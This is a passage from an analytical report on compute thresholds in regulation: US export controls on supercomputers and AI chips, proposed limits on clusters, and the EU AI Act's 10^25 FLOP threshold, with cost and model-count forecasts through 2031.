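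More advanced military work did use faster machines, but it had no clear minimum speed. A 1998 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines above 20,000. The president's report of August 2000, which justified the increase to 28,000, mentioned only 22 applications, according to GAO. Even a complete list would not have shown officials where to set the limit, because engineers tend to use the fastest computer they can get, and a program that ran at 25,000 MTOPS might also have run more slowly at 10,000.

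A limit based on sales is easier to enforce, and some experts proposed making it automatic. GAO describes a plan to require licenses only for computers fast enough to make the TOP500 list, or to rank above a higher place on it. Another proposal would have let a company export a new computer freely after selling perhaps 100 or 500 at home. One government official objected that a limit based on sales would have nothing to do with national security. A computer that sells poorly may be just as useful to a weapons laboratory as a popular one.

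The case for raising export limits to keep up with the market is strongest where foreign buyers can get equivalent machines elsewhere, because a license requirement then costs American companies sales without denying anyone computing power. The government has to study foreign supply to know whether they can, which the Commerce Department had not formally done in 2002.

### Weighted teraflops

In 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on what should replace MTOPS, if anything. The government eventually looked for a class of computers that were both valuable for military work and still possible to control. It settled on high-end machines built to special order, above all vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to long rows of 64-bit numbers. The Wassenaar countries adopted a new formula in December 2005, and the United States put it into effect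 in April 2006:

weighted teraflops = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

R is each processor's peak speed in teraflops at 64 bits. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, to reflect how much of their peak speed the two types achieved in practice.

Exporters now needed a license to ship computers rated above 0.75 weighted teraflops to tier 3 countries. A vector machine reaches that rating at a peak of 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary machine at 2.5, so the limit for ordinary machines was 13 to 25 times as high as in 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) rates 32 Itanium 2 processors at only 0.0614 weighted teraflops. These processors were faster successors to the chips behind the 2002 limit.

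The new measure had clear advantages. Companies could usually calculate it from published specifications, and it did not count calculations on short numbers. But it was still a theoretical peak that did not directly account for memory, and a single weight could only roughly represent the performance of a whole class of machines.

The new rules also largely gave up on controlling clusters. If a cluster used an ordinary network such as Ethernet, only its fastest single computer counted. In one example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a computer with four processors rates 0.00624 weighted teraflops, and a cluster of any number of these computers gets the same rating. A cluster of a thousand would have a combined peak of about 21 teraflops and still need no license. For ordinary clusters, the government had in effect accepted the view the State Department took in 2002. Machines with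 specially designed connections between their processors were still rated as a whole.

GAO again found the justification inadequate. The Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export since 2002, with extensive conditions on each. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would need no license, even for China or Russia. Officials had considered other thresholds but could not document why they chose 0.75.

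The Commerce and Defense Departments answered that their experts had compared data from government, industry and intelligence sources. Defense said a complete list of military uses was impractical and noted that computers became obsolete within three to six years. GAO replied that a machine too old for the American military could still be useful to another country. The importance of GAO's point depends on whether export limits are meant to keep the United States ahead or to prevent a particular weapons program.

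By 2006 the licensing system affected very few computer sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected license applications to fall by six, or about 90 percent, over the next six months, which implies that companies had been filing only about seven every half year.

The limit kept rising, to 8 weighted teraflops in 2014, 29 in 2018 and later 70, more than 90 times the 2006 limit. An ordinary machine now needs a peak of about 233 teraflops at 64 bits to exceed it. The measure excludes calculations at lower precision, so it is poorly suited to AI hardware, which the United States controls under separate rules. A single NVIDIA B300 chip is very fast at 4 bits but rates only about 0.4 weighted teraflops, below even the 2006 limit.

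## US export limits on AI chips and proposed limits on clusters

The separate US rules for AI chips date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department set a limit for chips exported to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited China's rapid progress toward exascale supercomputers and its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. It wrote that the Chinese military was using such systems to make faster and more accurate decisions.

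### Total processing performance

The limit uses a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, so data sheets usually list 2 × MacTOPS. For floating-point arithmetic, TPP is therefore the peak speed in teraflops times the number of bits.

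Exporters need a license for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that threshold at 300 teraflops at 16 bits, or 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, according to the text of the control reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a chip's TPP varies with precision, the highest value applies. The calculation excludes speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros.

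NVIDIA's A100, the chip used for GPT-4, peaks at 312 teraflops at 16 bits. Its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just above the limit. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, but each operation counts half as much, so the TPP is the same. The H100 peaks at 989 teraflops at 16 bits and has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

### Interconnect and density

Under the 2022 rule, the license requirement applied to chips that both met a speed threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Despite the slower connections, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model,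 a run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect test and kept the speed limit (National Law Review, 2023). It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip now needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density limit because Chinese companies could otherwise buy a larger number of smaller chips (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

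If NVIDIA had cut the A100's design in half and sold each half as a separate chip, each would have had a TPP of about 2,500, well below 4,800, and two together would have matched an A100. But each half would have had the same density as the full A100, which covers 826 square millimeters and has a density of 6.0. To get under the density limit, a manufacturer has to spread the same speed over more silicon, which makes the chip more expensive.

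The rule still leaves out every chip with a TPP below 1,600, or 100 teraflops at 16 bits. For data-center chips between that level and the main limits, it set a lower band of density limits. Exporters could ship chips in that band to China without a license if they notified the government and waited 25 days.

NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fit below the new limits as well. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower band begins for a chip of its density. The H20 does only 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so a language model serving a single user would answer slightly faster on the H20. The 2023 limits covered arithmetic speed, which training depends on, but not memory bandwidth, which inference depends on. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a license too, and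 in August it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

### A gaming card above the limit

NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card for games, went on sale in October 2022, days after the first rule came out. It peaks at 330 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 5,285, higher than the A100's. The 2022 rule didn't cover the card because it exchanges data with other cards far too slowly to meet the rule's interconnect test. Once that test was removed, the card needed government clearance.

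Officials had exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so that the rule would not cover more and more consumer products as they got faster. But the exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800, and the best gaming card was already above that. Exporters could send it to China only after the 25-day notification, much as they had to give ten days' notice for a Power Mac G4 in 1999.

TPP overstates how useful the RTX 4090 is for training. The card reaches 330 teraflops only when it adds up its results at 16 bits. Training usually requires 32-bit sums, which halve the speed, but the bit length used in the formula is only that of the numbers being multiplied. The card also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, while the larger version of the A100 has 80.

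NVIDIA responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has 11 percent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700. The next-generation RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so NVIDIA made a version of it for China too.

### From a worldwide rule to the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the license requirement to almost the whole world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this "diffusion rule" was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to the best models and large clusters. Most countries would have received a total quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The quota covered a country's whole supply of AI chips, while earlier rules had set limits for single chips.

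The quotas never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement left exporters unsure whether they still needed a license, as they had since 2023, to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The government did not confirm that they did until May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

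Policy toward China itself became looser. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 there, and AMD its MI325X, if the government received a 25 percent cut (JD Supra, 2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a license, but they would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

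| Chip | Peak at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 teraflops | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| A100 | 312 teraflops | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| RTX 4090 | 330 teraflops | 5,285 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 989 teraflops | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 teraflops | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| MI325X | 1,307 teraflops | 20,900 | 6.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 teraflops | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 4,000 teraflops | 140,000 | 19.2 |

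The ceilings are just above the MI325X and well below the B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. So officials apparently chose the products and then set the numbers to fit them, as they had with the 32-processor servers of 2002. Rubin's TPP is so high because it is calculated from the chip's 4-bit speed. At 16 bits it would be 64,000.

The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* criticizes the decision and describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so the decision mattered far more for training than for running models for a single user.

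The January rule also limited a company's shipments of a chip to China to half the quantity it had shipped to American customers. The company had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment.

### The position in December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since stopped supplying the H200 to China. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

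Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out this gap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. The bureau closed the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit also applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, and to chips that a data center already has and later uses for such a customer.

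Twelve million TPP is 750,000 teraflops at 16 bits, or about 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size could repeat GPT-3's training in 12 days but would need more than two years for GPT-4's. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Such a system can have the same TPP as a cluster that trains language models, so officials had to exempt it based on its use.

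The November rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule and replaced its worldwide license requirement with narrower requirements. These cover the United Arab Emirates and, with exceptions for American companies, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Congress may soon add further limits. By December 3, all the lawmakers whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism that reveals their location or detects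 when someone diverts them. None of the three bills was law as of December 4.

### Should the limits rise as chips improve?

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision by arguing that controls should change as technology does. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as expecting the sales to strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". American companies can spend the revenue on research, and customers who build their software around American chips are less likely to switch.

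In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares export limits on AI chips to his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

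Huawei's growth shows that Chinese buyers have a limited alternative to American chips. Its Ascend 910C peaks at about 780 teraflops at 16 bits, for a TPP of roughly 12,500, so China can make chips well above the American limit of 4,800. Even if all 572,000 chips had been that fast, the 880,000 licensed American chips would have provided about twice as much computing power. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because several countries could build a satellite without American parts, whereas the most advanced chips require machines that only a few companies make, in countries that also restrict their export.

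A fixed limit also becomes more burdensome over time because it covers more and more ordinary products. A leading data-center chip reached a TPP of 4,800 in 2020, and a gaming card reached it in 2022. If gaming cards keep improving, the limit will eventually cover mid-priced ones, and the government will spend its time on notifications about consumer hardware.

The main argument against raising the limit is that a chip doesn't become less useful when a better one appears. A hundred thousand H100s could train Grok 3 in 2025 and can still train a similar model today, or probably a better one, because algorithms have improved. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, one chip in December 2026 can do as much as 18 of the same chips could in October 2022. A fixed limit on hardware therefore becomes looser over time, and a rising one loosens faster. This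 was not a prominent issue in the 1990s, when officials mostly worried about programs whose methods changed slowly.

Supporters of higher limits can answer that the purpose is to keep the United States ahead. In October 2022, the new H100's TPP was 3.3 times the limit. Rubin's is 6.7 times the raised ceiling of 21,000, so the gap between the best American chip and the best that China may apply to buy is wider than it was in 2022. A company restricted to H200s would need nearly nine of them to match one Rubin at low precision, and four at 16 bits.

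Both sides can therefore cite the same chips, because the right limit depends on its aim. If the aim is to keep China from training a model with a particular military use, the limit should stay where it is or fall, because China's ability to train one depends on the total computation available to it. The limit can rise if the aim is to keep China from overtaking the United States, as long as American companies get better chips sooner and in larger numbers. The government has invoked both aims, but the ceiling on TPP in the January rule and the cap of half the American volume fit the second better.

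One rule does contain a scheduled increase. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is above the export limits unless they can show that it isn't. One way to show this is to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-center products, the transistor limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This is an increase of a third over four years, much slower than the growth in chip speed. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

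### Limits on clusters

Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by combining many chips that fall below it, as they could with the old limits on single computers. Some proposals therefore apply to the whole cluster.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The rule applied only to machines in one data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Owners had to disclose the cluster's location and total computing power, but they needed no permission to build or use it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

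A speed of 10^20 FLOP/s is 100 million teraflops. A cluster this fast would have reached the order's separate threshold for training a model in less than 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent utilization. Reaching that speed at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s, slightly more than the 100,000 that trained Grok 3.

But the order did not specify a precision. It counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a company could also have reached the limit with 50,000 H100s at 8 bits. The difference is much larger for Rubin chips. Reaching the limit takes 25,000 at 16 bits but only about 2,900, or 40 racks, at 4 bits. If the order were still in force, a medium-sized data center could become subject to it without any new hardware if developers switched to training at lower precision. TPP largely avoids this problem.

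Treaty proposals set much lower limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was formerly called the Singularity Institute, whose director posted the news of the teraflop consumer chip in 2001. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. Governments would have to locate every group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a registered site, where inspectors could monitor its use. The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put chip factories under supervision.

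Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 15,800 teraflops. A standard server with eight H100s would be under the limit, but one with eight B200s would exceed it, as would four Rubin chips. In their book of the same year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggested an even lower limit of eight of the best graphics processors of 2024, or about 7,900 teraflops. In 2001 Yudkowsky had welcomed the prospect that a medium-sized project could soon afford the hardware for "true AI".

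The draft needs such a low limit because a project could divide its hardware among many small, unregistered sites. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, two-thirds of what GPT-3 took, and would need five years to reach the prohibited 10^24. This leaves a margin of safety today, but better training methods would reduce it. If the computing needed to match the original GPT-4 keeps falling threefold a year, 16 H100s could train a model to that level in about ten weeks by the end of 2028. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods, and compliance with that restriction would be much harder to verify than the location of chips.

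### Who could own this much in 2031?

An H100 cost roughly $30,000 when it was new. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same speed will cost about one-seventh as much in five years.

| Limit | Teraflops at 16 bits | H100-equivalents | Cost at H100 prices | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 7,900 | 8 | $240,000 | $33,000 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 15,800 | 16 | $480,000 | $65,000 |
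| US rule on remote access, 2026 | 750,000 | 750 | $23 million | $3 million |
| US executive order, 2023 | 100 million | 101,000 | $3 billion | $410 million |

These prices cover only the chips. A dental practice or a secondary school could afford the $65,000 of hardware in the MIRI draft, as could some private individuals. A mid-sized company could afford 750 H100-equivalents.

Gaming cards could make computing power at the lowest limits common even sooner. By TPP, 38 RTX 5090s match 16 H100s, and they cost $76,000 at today's list price. They also have nearly as much total memory, though the connections between them are much slower. If inspectors counted such cards, a large gaming café could exceed the limit. However, the price of this computing power may fall slowly, since TPP per dollar at list price rose by less than 2 percent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090.

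Few organizations would own 10^20 FLOP/s even in 2031, because only large companies and governments could easily spend $410 million. But data centers above the limit would no longer be unusual. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's November count already average 165,000 H100-equivalents, well above the limit. A cluster at the limit has about 1/160 of their combined computing power. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, the share would fall to about 1/15,000 by 2031. Growth probably can't stay that fast until then, given what companies already spend, but even at half the annual growth rate the share would fall to about 1/2,600.

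A register of small clusters would be easier to enforce for data-center chips than for gaming cards. A few companies design and make nearly all data-center chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory. The industry has called tracking chips after sale untested and possibly infeasible. But according to Eastland, NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are. That would help find chips whose owners cooperate, but not the H100s that companies bought years ago, which would still count toward a limit of 16.

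## The European Union's threshold for AI models

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the total number of operations used to train a single model, whereas limits on chips and clusters apply to hardware that can be used for many things. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a total that 10,000 H100s would reach in about a month at 40 percent utilization.

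### Duties above 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. For example, a model might make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Like the developer of any general-purpose model, it must also keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers don't have to keep the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

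The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the law, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. Companies should estimate the total computation used to train a model before the main training run begins. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per parameter for each token, takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company planning this has to notify the Commission before it has a model to test. Its estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

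According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. It must provide evidence, such as test scores or, before training, forecasts of those scores. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that the underlying risk remains. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and it can reverse a favorable decision if the facts change.

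The most promising argument for the company in the example is that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability and expects the level to change over time. The company would train its model with about a fortieth of the compute used for Grok 4, so it would have a much better case in December 2026 than in 2023, though it would still have to go through the procedure.

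The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the factors the Commission must consider. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

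### What counts toward the total

According to the preamble to the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, all computation meant to improve a model before its release counts toward the threshold. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count synthetic data that anyone can download, which is hard to tell apart from other public text.

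Several large uses of computing power don't count:

- tests of the model's abilities and safety;
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the company's staff how to train better;
- training a helper model, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

Because the threshold excludes computing power used for research, a company can use far more than 10^25 FLOP to find a good training method and then apply it in a training run that stays below the threshold.

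If a developer keeps improving a model after the main pretraining run, the Commission treats all the versions as one model and adds up their training compute. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through later reinforcement learning.

### Smaller models and modified ones

The guidelines also help companies determine whether their model is general-purpose. The Commission generally assumes it is if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. It chose this figure because that amount of computation is typical for models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A single server with eight H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about a year at 40 percent utilization.

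This lower threshold is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 can be. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23, which universities and nonprofits had trained for research, were not typical of the models it wanted to cover. Even so, Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the new threshold, and possibly another 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

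Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

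Few companies come near this limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A company can therefore change what a model can do without coming close to the one-third limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and expects the rule to matter more in the future.

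### Why 10^25, and whether it will change

Lawmakers wanted to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the threshold and Gemini Ultra, the largest model at the time, at about five times. The threshold therefore separated the best models of 2023 from the rest, but nobody had shown that risks begin at that point. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) points out that no government has justified choosing its threshold over a higher or lower one.

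The preamble calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act requires the Commission to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies parts of the AI Act, has applied since July 27, 2026, according to Mayer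 Brown (2026). It did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page showing the law as of that date.

In December 2023, the threshold was a fifth of the computation used in the largest known training run. The Commission would have to raise it to 10^26 floating-point operations to make it a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Developers have had to meet these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On July 31, 2026, it opened a channel for companies that build on another developer's model to report violations (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using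 general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025, including Grok 4 (released in July 2025), have until August 2027 to comply.

### How many models exceed the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used data from Epoch AI and found four models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. Epoch AI listed 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. Developers had disclosed the training compute of few of these models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one official figure above the threshold, for Inflection-2, and the others were outside estimates.

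Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by 2028. They started from the computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast based on chip supply and the 6.3-fold annual growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assumed that companies would use 40 percent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

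Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that the largest model of each year would use between 5 and 50 percent of it. In past data, each tenfold step up in model size had received about ten times as much compute in total, so models within a factor of ten of the largest got about 90 percent. A program then drew models at random from each size range until it had used up the compute, and counted those above each threshold. The table gives the median of 1,000 runs and the range that contained 90 percent of them.

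| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The result depends heavily on the share of compute that goes to the largest model. If that model takes half of a year's training compute, at most two models can be that large, but if it takes 5 percent, up to 20 can.

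When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the actual counts all fell within its ranges, but this is a weak test because they had based the method on data from those years. The result for 2024 is better evidence, although the forecasters had supplied the size of that year's largest model. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, against 24 in Epoch AI's data.

The forecast for 10^25 seems to be holding up. Epoch AI had added six models in the two months before its April 2025 count. Extrapolating that pace gives about 90 models in December 2026, well within the forecast range of 51 to 119. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

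The number of models above 10^26 may grow more slowly than the median forecast. Epoch AI estimates that at least three models from 2025 exceeded that level: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Three is only just enough to reach the bottom of the forecast range for that year. Anthropic says that most of its frontier models did not exceed 10^26.

These figures differ from the number of models the Act covers, because some Chinese models aren't sold in Europe and Epoch AI's database leaves out less prominent ones. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. That list is a better guide to the law's reach than outside estimates of compute.

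### A threshold relative to the largest model

In this forecast, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows by more each year. Kumar and Manning's alternative is to cover only models whose training compute is within a certain factor of the largest training run to date. With a factor of ten, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. The ranges are wide, from 6 to 35 models, but a regulator could plan its staffing around a fairly steady workload.

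If Grok 4 was the largest training run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. If Claude Mythos took 10^27 FLOP to train, as Greenblatt speculated, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of Anthropic's other models would be exempt.

The example also shows that the threshold would be difficult to set, because someone has to know the size of the largest run. The Commission receives totals from developers that sell in Europe, but announcing the threshold would reveal a company's confidential figure. It could not rely on outside estimates either, because a large revision to the estimate for the largest model would move the threshold for every developer. Epoch AI, for example, more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5.

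Companies would still have some certainty. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, and because the record can only rise, a company planning a new model would never face a stricter threshold than today's.

Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, which would cover the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures, including compute. The European Union's threshold for the risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60 percent of the median income. But a percentile threshold would still cover more models, and so create more work, if companies released more of them.

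A moving threshold suits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which depends on the most advanced models of the time. Heim and Koessler conclude from this definition that the Commission would have to raise the threshold as the largest models grow. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a larger one appears. A moving threshold would still release it from the extra duties, unless the Commission designated it individually.

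### The case for counting training compute

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best available first filter. Regulators can use it to find the few models that deserve attention, then decide from tests and risk assessments which safeguards each one needs. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, placing additional duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

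They accept that the measure is crude. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risks, but none of these links is exact. They think the measure's practical advantages make up for this.

Several of those advantages apply to the company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It can calculate the total from two planned figures, whereas test results and user numbers don't exist yet. If it rents H100s, the run will take about 8.4 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. The cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours without seeing the model or its training data.

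The total also reflects what a company can afford. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chip time, too much for most universities and small firms. The threshold will become a weaker indicator of a company's resources if the Commission leaves it unchanged. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost about $1.2 million at the end of 2028.

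Another of their claims, that a developer can't easily avoid the threshold without making its model worse, holds only for large reductions in computation. The company could cut its training text from 20 trillion to 16 trillion tokens and finish at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its prediction error would then rise by only about 1 percent, according to the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues found. If the threshold were a tenth of the computation it had planned, avoiding it would raise the error by about 12 percent. A company just above the threshold can therefore avoid it with little loss of performance, but one training a model the size of Grok 4 cannot.

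Heim and Koessler would also count only pretraining, because fine-tuning used little compute, was often repeated and was hard to track. The Act counts both pretraining and fine-tuning, which looks like the better choice now that developers use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

### The case against

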